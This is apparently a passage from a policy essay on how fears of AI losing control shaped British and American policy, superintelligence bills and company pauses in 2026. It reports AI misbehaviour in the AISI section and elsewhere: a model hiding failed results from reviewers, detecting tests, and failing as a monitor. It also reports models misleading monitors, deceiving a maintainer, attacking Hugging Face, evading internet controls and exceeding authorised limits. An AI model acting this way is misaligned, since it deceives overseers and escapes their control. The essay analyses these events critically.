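In the late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs summarised, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be concerned that it would end the human race: 49 per cent were, compared with 36 per cent of everyone surveyed. They may have known less than they thought. In a Rutgers survey, 82 per cent of daily AI users said they understood the basics, but when asked to judge 12 statements about AI, they got 49 per cent right, about the same as the overall average of 48. People can also use a chatbot every day without learning how AI agents behave in a laboratory.

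Slovic also argued that an accident can frighten people far out of proportion to the damage it does if they take it as a sign of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time but cost the nuclear industry enormously. The attack on Hugging Face could have a similar effect, since the people it alarmed most worried less about the stolen data than about what more capable agents might do.

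None of this makes the public's fear irrational. Slovic thought that ordinary people often have legitimate concerns that a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether the people at risk agreed to take the risk. Critics of the public's fear of nuclear power could at least compare the number of people it had killed with the number killed by coal. There is no such record for loss of control over AI, and dread doesn't make people worse at judging a danger that nobody has yet been able to measure.

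## How the warnings reached governments

Two-thirds of Americans think their government does too little to regulate AI, but in September 2026 the United States still had no mandatory national framework, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). People in Britain seem about as uneasy, and their prime minister has made human control of AI the main goal of his year leading the G20. Public fear alone can't explain why the two governments differ. Warnings from scientists and companies may have persuaded some governments directly, or governments may have had other reasons to act and found the warnings convenient.

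### How to tell whether a warning changed policy

A warning can't have caused a policy that came before it. Even a warning that came first may not have caused the policy, because a third event, such as the release of a striking new model, may have prompted both. Officials' stated reasons help, although politicians often give the reason that sounds best. The content of a policy is also evidence of its motive. We would expect a government that fears losing control of AI to want ways to inspect and stop it, one worried mainly about jobs to offer retraining or wage support, and one worried mainly about China to try to build AI faster.

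The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term *focusing event* for a sudden, rare and harmful event that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. Such an event can push a neglected problem up the agenda and help groups already demanding change, though it often draws attention without leading to new laws.

An open letter isn't a focusing event, because nothing has happened except that people signed it. If Birkland's theory applies to AI, letters alone should change little, and the incidents of July 2026 should have changed more.

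### 2023: two open letters and a summit

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter urging developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes a question from the letter: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

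That November, Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the creation of AISI. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "unintended issues of control", and 28 countries and the EU signed it, including the United States and China, as tomsmilton notes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. The letters seem to have worked, but a fuller timeline makes this less certain:

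| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 29 March | A British white paper promises a "pro-innovation" approach to AI |
| 24 April | Britain announces £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| 30 May | The extinction statement appears |
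| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place |

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to the meeting on 24 May. Sunak recalled the three company heads warning him that AI was improving faster and faster and would greatly affect government, employment and national security. He said the speed had surprised even them. The extinction statement, which all three signed, can't have prompted the meeting because it appeared six days later. By then the government had already announced the taskforce that later became AISI, and presented it partly as a way to build up British industry.

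The letter calling for a pause came first, but no government imposed one. The warnings probably influenced the subject of the summit more than the decision to spend money on AI. A government interested only in investment would have had little reason to bring China and the United States together to discuss loss of control. The company heads' private advice may well have mattered more than either letter, because they could warn Sunak in person and GPT-4 had just made such warnings easier to believe.

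Six months after the Bletchley summit, 25 leading researchers wrote in *Science* that governments had not done enough. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), they wanted mandatory risk assessments and "safety cases", which would require developers to show that a system is safe before using it, as in aviation. They also compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the $6.7 billion budget of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines.

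### 2025: governments turn to growth and security

The researchers got few of the binding rules they wanted. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. The next month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

British ministers still gave loss of control some attention. Kyle based his warning about risks from the models themselves on the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and told Parliament that the country must not ignore those risks. But when the UK government announced AISI's first trends report that December, it promised to keep investing in AI testing so that AI "delivers growth, new jobs, improved public services". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised the report for relying on evidence rather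 than speculation.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. One signatory appealed to the Labour government in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but more than a year after the election the government had not introduced a bill, which the signatory blamed on "competing priorities".

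This episode is the best evidence that fear does not automatically drive policy. The warnings were public, eminent people supported them, and the British government had already promised to act, but little happened. That fits Birkland's theory, because no AI agent had yet attacked anyone. However, a weak economy and a new American president who wanted faster development could also explain why so little happened.

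### 2026: from the incidents to Burnham's testimony

Before the July incidents, British ministers were alarmed about AI for a different reason, its threat to cybersecurity. In April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, warned business leaders that new models could find software weaknesses that only a few highly skilled criminals had been able to find before. In June, during a House of Lords exchange on AI and national security, the government's spokesperson stressed its £1.6 billion investment in Britain's own AI industry.

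Then, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, staff at AI companies published a letter of warning, and Burnham became prime minister. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment that month, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected Burnham's challenge to be balancing domestic priorities with a more dangerous world. In November he told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office, according to The Straits Times.

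Burnham's policy took shape over several months. On 9 September, after Hubinger's warning that AI could kill everyone, MPs questioned Burnham about the danger, and he acknowledged "risks to national security", as AJ Bell reported. Two weeks later he said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Britain would pursue international rules when it led the G20. AISI's letter can't have prompted this plan, because AISI wrote it two months later.

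The last steps began with the cyberattack on the benefits ministry in the final week of November. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday the 28th, AISI dated its letter the 29th, and Burnham testified on the 30th. The Prime Minister's Office published its account of his testimony that afternoon and released the letter ten minutes later. Burnham already had a plan, and the letter gave him evidence for it and made it more urgent.

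The cyberattack may have had as much influence as the letter. The Bank of England had warned of risks from frontier AI the same week, and the National Cyber Security Centre had told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. But the attack looks like misuse, so it is a good reason to improve computer security but a much weaker reason to think that AI is escaping human control.

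Burnham's proposals respond to both dangers. He wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers to be open about the risks, and outside experts to check their work. He also wants to keep AI out of the hands of "bad actors". But the fear of losing control has so far influenced Britain's diplomacy more than its rules for companies at home. The binding rules in his announcement concern computer security. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would increase fines. To keep AI itself under control, he proposed international talks, and AISI is drafting voluntary standards.

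### What AISI told the prime minister

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its research director, signed the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They write that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. They also write that nobody knows how to make sure a model "consistently acts as its developers intend", according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

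They are "highly uncertain" about their central forecast, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Inc. Russia reports that AISI thinks AI could substantially speed up progress as soon as 2027. It also reports AISI's reasons for doubt: developers may run short of computing power or new training data, and models may be unable to interpret ambiguous results without help. AISI acknowledges that many of its figures come from the developers' own assessments.

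Some of the evidence was already well known, such as the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic and METR's estimate that the company's models are improving twice as fast. AISI added figures from OpenAI showing that for each day a researcher there works, the agents they direct do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days, up from half a day at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice what the company paid its researchers, excluding shares.

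These figures show that OpenAI's researchers use much more AI than they did. They are poor evidence of how much more research gets done, because an agent can work for six days on an experiment that fails. The price comparison is even weaker evidence, since OpenAI presumably doesn't pay the customer's price to run its own models.

AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence, because AISI ran them itself. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) reports that in 85 per cent of runs the model suspected it was being tested, although AISI had tried to disguise the tests. Faisal adds that Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When AISI used Astra to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19 per cent of the known violations, and 51 per cent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

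The other model's reasoning seems to have led Astra to judge the violations acceptable, even though extra information should help a reviewer. Anthropic found a similar problem when Mythos 5's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled a monitoring system.

This is a serious problem if AI does more of the checking. AISI expects that if models write more code and run more experiments than people can inspect, developers will have other models do the inspecting. If two independent reviewers each missed 19 per cent of violations, about 4 per cent would get past both, and if each missed 51 per cent, 26 per cent would. Two copies of the same model would probably miss more, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

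De Zoete and Burnikell also warn that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may appear only once it is under way. Developers use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. This is a good reason to prepare early, but it makes the warning difficult to test, because clear evidence would be missing at first even if the warning were right. AISI could make it easier to test by saying which measurements it expects to change, and by when.

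Burnham gave MPs the main caveat from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reading out the words "highly uncertain", and said the outlook was not "all doom". But his own phrase, "dangerous tipping point", conveys less doubt than AISI's *Technical primer*, a guide to AI research automation published the same day. The primer explains that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

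### Why the United States responded differently

The American government had much the same evidence. The attack on Hugging Face was public, and both companies whose figures AISI cited are American. But Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote in September that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to the Associated Press, he has made winning the AI race against China a top priority. AISI's American counterpart still receives about $10 million a year, as it did in 2024, which is about an eighth of AISI's budget.

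Trump's administration has nevertheless intervened more forcefully than his rhetoric suggests. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, and Mythos 5 returned only in a limited form with more safeguards. A member of the House of Lords complained that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to respond. The White House has also set up a voluntary scheme that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, and in September it signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies.

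The order against Anthropic may have had little to do with losing control of AI. A government that feared criminals or foreign spies would also want to add safeguards and limit access. Still, the order shows that a government can act against a developer even while publicly dismissing the fear of losing control. A government that shares the fear may have to depend on developers' goodwill. In September, for example, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.

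National interest probably explains much of the contrast. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the United States would lose more than Britain by slowing them down. Britain can also gain influence by testing other countries' models and hosting negotiations. One comparison can't prove this, because the two countries differ in many other ways. But both governments had the same evidence of danger, so the evidence can't explain why they reacted so differently.

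Some members of Congress responded to the warnings. Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, shared Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. But TheWrap reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced their bill to ban superintelligence the week before its article on the warnings. Since bills take time to draft, Coxon probably helped to publicise this one rather than prompting it. Hubinger, whose estimate also alarmed politicians, wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence.

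### Jobs, electricity and China

None of Burnham's four principles protects workers, which suggests that fear of unemployment isn't behind his plan. He mentions jobs mainly as something AI could create. Parliament has shown more interest in the danger to jobs. In July, a Commons committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. By September, it still had no workable date, and its chair complained in a letter published by UK Parliament that AISI had proposed a date when MPs would be away.

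Concern about jobs may still affect policy indirectly. A politician who wants to restrict AI because it might escape control can win votes from people who want to restrict it because it might take their jobs. When the politician and these voters support the same law, it is hard to tell which fear produced it.

Votes against data centres are also a poor measure of the fear of losing control of AI, since voters may be thinking about their bills, the noise or the local water supply. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and in November 2025 Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity prices in Georgia after a campaign about rising bills. Some American voters also decided ballot measures about data centres in November 2026.

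The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that some opposition to data centres depends on what the computers inside are doing. Support for banning a local data centre fell by about a third when its AI systems would have to meet safety and other requirements, even though the building and its electricity use would be the same.

The midterm elections that month are even harder to interpret as a verdict on AI. Few voters had told pollsters that AI was a leading issue for them, and many trusted neither party to handle it. A candidate who favoured strict AI rules could easily have won or lost because of prices or immigration.

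Rivalry with China gives governments a reason to resist restrictions on AI, because a country that slows down alone may fall behind. Trump accepts this argument, but Blaise Metreweli, who runs Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, drew almost the opposite conclusion in a December speech. Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026) reports her saying that no country could make AI safe alone, since a model released anywhere might be a danger everywhere. She called for cooperation with China even though she also considers Beijing a security risk.

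Whether rivalry leads to a race or to negotiations depends partly on what officials fear most. Officials who mainly fear that China will win will see slowing down as reckless, but winning is much less reassuring to those who fear that nobody will be able to control the resulting AI. The fear of losing control can therefore change what governments think they are competing for, and so change policy even without a ban or a pause.

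### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Companies' interests are the hardest to separate from the fear because companies provide much of the evidence for it. Sunak listened to three company heads before he founded AISI, and Burnham spoke to two of them shortly before he testified. Critics suspect *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage.

Regulation can reduce competition through fixed costs. If a set of safety tests costs £20 million a year, a company with £40 billion in revenue will spend 0.05 per cent of it on them. A company with £100 million in revenue would spend 20 per cent, and might give up. The large company could then support the rule sincerely and still benefit from having fewer competitors.

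In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) of Chatham House, an international affairs think tank, wrote that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as cover for entrenching American AI companies or escalating rivalry with Beijing. This is a better criticism than dismissing the warnings as marketing, because even true warnings can be used to justify rules that protect the wrong people.

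In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that the company had supported a California safety law that exempted businesses with revenue below $500 million. This answers part of the charge, because such an exemption spares small companies the fixed costs of compliance.

The rules he proposed in November 2026 would also restrict Anthropic. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they would let the government block unsafe models and would place independent evaluators inside companies, with access similar to an employee's. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to propose such limits on itself. But the rules might also help Anthropic keep its lead, because if every leading developer had to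 delay, it could be harder for any of them to overtake the others.

Amodei has no similar answer to the complaint about China. He opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so rivalry with China is part of his case. Someone who shares his view of China may find this reasonable, but it gives American companies a permanent argument against stopping.

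Amodei also suggested that the law might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors, while Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) cites Reuters' comment that the difference reflects investor pressure to release profitable models, and reports that Amodei may lengthen Anthropic's wait.

A cynic could say that Anthropic wants credit for a sacrifice it won't make. Its defenders could say that it wants a law because a company that waits 90 days alone will fall behind less careful ones. Both explanations fit what Anthropic has done so far. Better evidence would be whether it supports a rule that burdens it more than its competitors.

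## Bans and pauses on AI development

The strictest bill before Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would burden every leading American developer. Senator Bernie Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced it in the Senate on 23 September (S. 5493), and Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day (H.R. 10538). Amodei rejects the bill's central measure, a pause. He and the heads of OpenAI would let development continue under conditions.

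### What the bill would forbid

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily halt work on other advanced AI. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' announcement, a system counts as superintelligence if it exceeds human abilities "across most domains" or has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

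The sponsors had narrowed the first part since their original announcement. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar first announced it, would have banned any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That wording might have covered chatbots already on sale, since a model can match people at a broad range of tasks and still be worse than people at most others.

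The halt in the House bill would apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train a finished model further to adapt it) such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Afterwards, developers would have to submit plans before building a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

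This is really a moratorium, though its sponsors call it a pause, and its conditions could take a long time to meet. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies about three months after the president signed the law creating it in 2002, but those agencies already existed. An administration that disliked the new department could prolong the halt by leaving the department's posts empty, or undermine the halt by declining to prosecute violators.

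Company decision-makers and others who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. The heaviest penalty, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", would force a company to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

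A government is unlikely to dissolve a major AI company lightly. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. A large fine that a company expects to pay may deter it more than a threat of dissolution that it doesn't believe.

### How the definition applies to three systems

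The bill would allow a chess program that no person can beat, because it exceeds people in only one domain and playing chess gives it no way to disempower anyone. A program that only designs viruses is a harder case. If it could design one that killed everyone, a court would have to decide whether the program itself had the capability to destroy humanity or whether only the person who made the virus did. The sponsors seem to have anticipated this. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That would probably cover the virus program.

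A broad model that helps build better models, as Claude does at Anthropic, is harder to classify. Whether it exceeds people in "most domains" depends on how someone divides up human ability, and on whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best specialist. Suppose the model beats people in four of the ten domains on a list, including mathematics and programming. If someone splits those two into five specialities each, and the model beats people in all of them, the same model's share of wins rises from 40 per cent to 67 per cent, or 12 domains out of 18.

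Casar has said that the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans". Anthropic could reply that Claude develops AI with people, under their supervision, rather than instead of them. The precursor characteristics would be a bigger problem for Anthropic, because they include the capacity to deceive humans. Any model that can write a convincing lie has that capacity, and Mythos 5 used invented identities on a real software maintainer in July. Read literally, the bill would ban most chatbots, which its sponsors presumably don't intend. The department's rules would need to distinguish the ability to deceive people from a tendency to do so.

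The third case is an existing model above the threshold. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone can download, as Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports. A common rule of thumb for estimating training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

Active parameters are the adjustable numbers a model uses to process each token, or piece of text. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold if Amazon had trained it on more than about 30 trillion tokens. Some developers have reported training models on more than that.

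If Ergo is above the threshold, people could presumably keep using it, because the deployment ban applies to unreleased systems. But nobody could lawfully fine-tune it, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has invited people to do so. The government could enforce this rule much more easily against Amazon than against thousands of people who had already downloaded the model.

The same rule could prevent developers from fixing their models. A developer that discovered its released model was helping criminals hack hospitals might want to fine-tune the model to refuse. Unless the law exempted such work, the developer could only leave the fault in place or withdraw the model.

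### Whether a law can define superintelligence

These cases support the objection that "superintelligence" is too vague a term for a legal ban. Supporters can reply that laws already use vague words such as "unsafe", which regulators and courts make more precise over time. The bill also requires recklessness for a prison sentence, which normally means ignoring a known risk, so nobody should go to prison for an honest mistake about a borderline system. But American courts can still strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and a possible 20-year sentence would give defendants reason to bring a challenge. The law would be fairer if the department had to publish the tests it would use before anyone could be prosecuted under the definition.

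A compute threshold is much clearer, since a developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins. But it measures how much computation went into a system, not how dangerous the system is. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to get the same ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. A fixed threshold would therefore gradually miss models it was meant to catch.

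Two bills before Congress address this problem differently. The Sanders bill lets one official adjust the threshold every year. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and requires Congress to approve any change. Sanders's method would keep up with the technology better, but it would let a single official extend the halt to much of the industry.

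The two bills also define superintelligence differently. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition mentions long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to a summary at Congress Docket. A system that could answer any question brilliantly but acted only when asked might therefore count as superintelligent under one bill but not the other.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to regulating models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so official approval could become "a sort of safety-washing", according to Common Dreams (2026). This is a good argument against relying on approvals, but it also applies to a ban on superintelligence, because officials who can't measure a model's dangers may not know whether the ban covers it. The compute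 threshold avoids this problem because officials can apply it without judging how dangerous a model is.

### The bill after Sanders's speech

On 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. He conceded that AI might proceed safely without congressional action, but said he would "be rather safe than sorry", according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He also said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to restrict data centres. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, counts fewer, with about 33 of roughly 45 restrictive measures passed, and thinks voters' concerns were mainly local.

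After the speech, the bill remained in committee in both chambers. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the next one, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Its prospects will then be somewhat better because Democrats won control of both chambers in November. One Democratic member, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, wants the halt and the ban at the top of the party's agenda. But Trump can veto any bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. His Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

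Even people who fear superintelligence disagree about the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed it and said the present path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators outside the United States on similar bans, according to Pinsent Masons.

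### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei has proposed a milder measure, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors. People would study the model during that time, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from speeding up.

A waiting period limits how often one generation of AI can help build the next. With a 14-day wait, the length of Anthropic's own, this could happen at most 26 times a year. With a 60-day wait it could happen at most six times, and with a 90-day wait, four. The real numbers would be lower because training also takes time.

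However, the wait doesn't limit how much better each new model can be. In the simple model of self-improvement described earlier, with *r* at 1.2, four rounds would make AI about 87 times as capable. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit safety group, similarly says that Amodei's waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

A developer would lose less time than the length of the wait, because it could carry on with its older models. If the new model would have made the work *g* times as fast, a wait of *w* days costs

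*w* × (1 − 1/*g*) days of progress.

| Speed of work with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The wait is therefore most burdensome when the new model is much better than the old one, which is also when people most need time to examine it. This is an attractive feature of the proposal, but it is less clear that fourteen days would be enough. That is much longer than the three days Apollo had to test GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its own security breaches.

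Anthropic's rule also exempts work on safety, security and alignment. Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides which work qualifies. The distinction can be hard to draw, since a model that finds errors in training code for a safety project may also make the next model more capable.

Another critic, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, says that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill it has supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has promised to make his new proposals a top priority. Bullock suggests testing this by writing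 them into a strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The passages that Phillips quotes give no numbers for the limits or the thresholds, so readers can't tell from them whether the proposal would have stopped any model that OpenAI has built or plans to build.

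A limit of this kind needs a measure of how capable AI is. OpenAI has put forward perplexity, the measure of text prediction that it invited other developers to publish in November. To calculate it, researchers give a model some text and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each word that actually came next. For *N* words,

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*N*), where *p*ₙ is the probability of the last word.

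Suppose the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, is easy to measure, and a regulator could set a precise limit on it without first defining intelligence. But it is a poor guide to how far AI exceeds people. Language models already predict text better than people do, yet people are still better at many other things. Developers also train models further after the models have learned to predict text, and this later training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity. A model could become more dangerous while staying within a perplexity limit.

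### What the companies paused in 2026

Several developers had said that they would stop voluntarily if their systems became too dangerous. But in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause may achieve little if a less careful rival takes the lead. But the new policy makes Anthropic least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is when every company has the strongest reason to neglect safety. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

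OpenAI's pauses followed its security failures. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some of its *reinforcement learning*, or training by reward, for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got past its internet controls, OpenAI announced a broader pause in work on its most capable models. It set no end date and said it would resume training once confident in additional safeguards.

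OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving the model was a sacrifice for a company that sells access to its models, but it didn't end that line of development, and OpenAI has since published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

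| Pause in 2026 | Length | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back Mythos | February to June | The release date, but not use inside the company |
| OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Only OpenAI's statements |
| OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Only OpenAI's statements |
| OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | Only OpenAI's statements |
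| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No new release date | That the public can't use it, but not whether staff can |
| Anthropic delayed its next training run | At least six weeks, to January | A disclosure to investors, but not the original date |

Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's delay was not prompted by an incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests it used the time, though the number doesn't show how serious the issues were. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

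Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a new model. Common Dreams overstated this when it described the company as "halting development" of its most advanced models. Profile reports that smaller-scale work continues and that Amodei expects this to recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

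None of these announcements gives a financial cost, and it is uncertain how much advantage was lost. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so at least one major rival didn't slow its releases to match Anthropic.

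The best public evidence that Anthropic's latest delay happened is the document it filed in October before selling shares. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" and warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. But investors, like the public, couldn't see the original schedule. Confirming a training pause would require an inspector with access to the company's plans and computing records.

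### Whether rivals would simply carry on

Competition makes voluntary pauses fragile even when all the competitors would like to slow down. In January, Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes both men in support of restriction. But conditional promises like these can leave everyone waiting for someone else to go first.

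A law would stop careful American companies from losing out to less careful American rivals, because it would bind them all at once. Altman and Brockman make the same argument for shared standards. It is the best argument for legislating rather than relying on voluntary pauses.

The law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, a six-week American halt would erase about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a year-long halt would erase all of it. The loss could be smaller, since Chinese developers might progress more slowly without new American models to learn from.

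The Sanders bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence abroad. Amodei also supports tighter export controls, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China, according to The Business Times. They might slow Chinese developers during an American halt, but could make China less willing to sign an agreement.

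According to Casar, some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause unless there is an international agreement. Their condition would protect the American lead but let any country block the pause by refusing to sign. Sanders would halt American development while negotiating an international agreement. That would immediately reduce the danger from American systems, but not the danger from systems built elsewhere unless the negotiations succeeded.

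### What would improve during a halt

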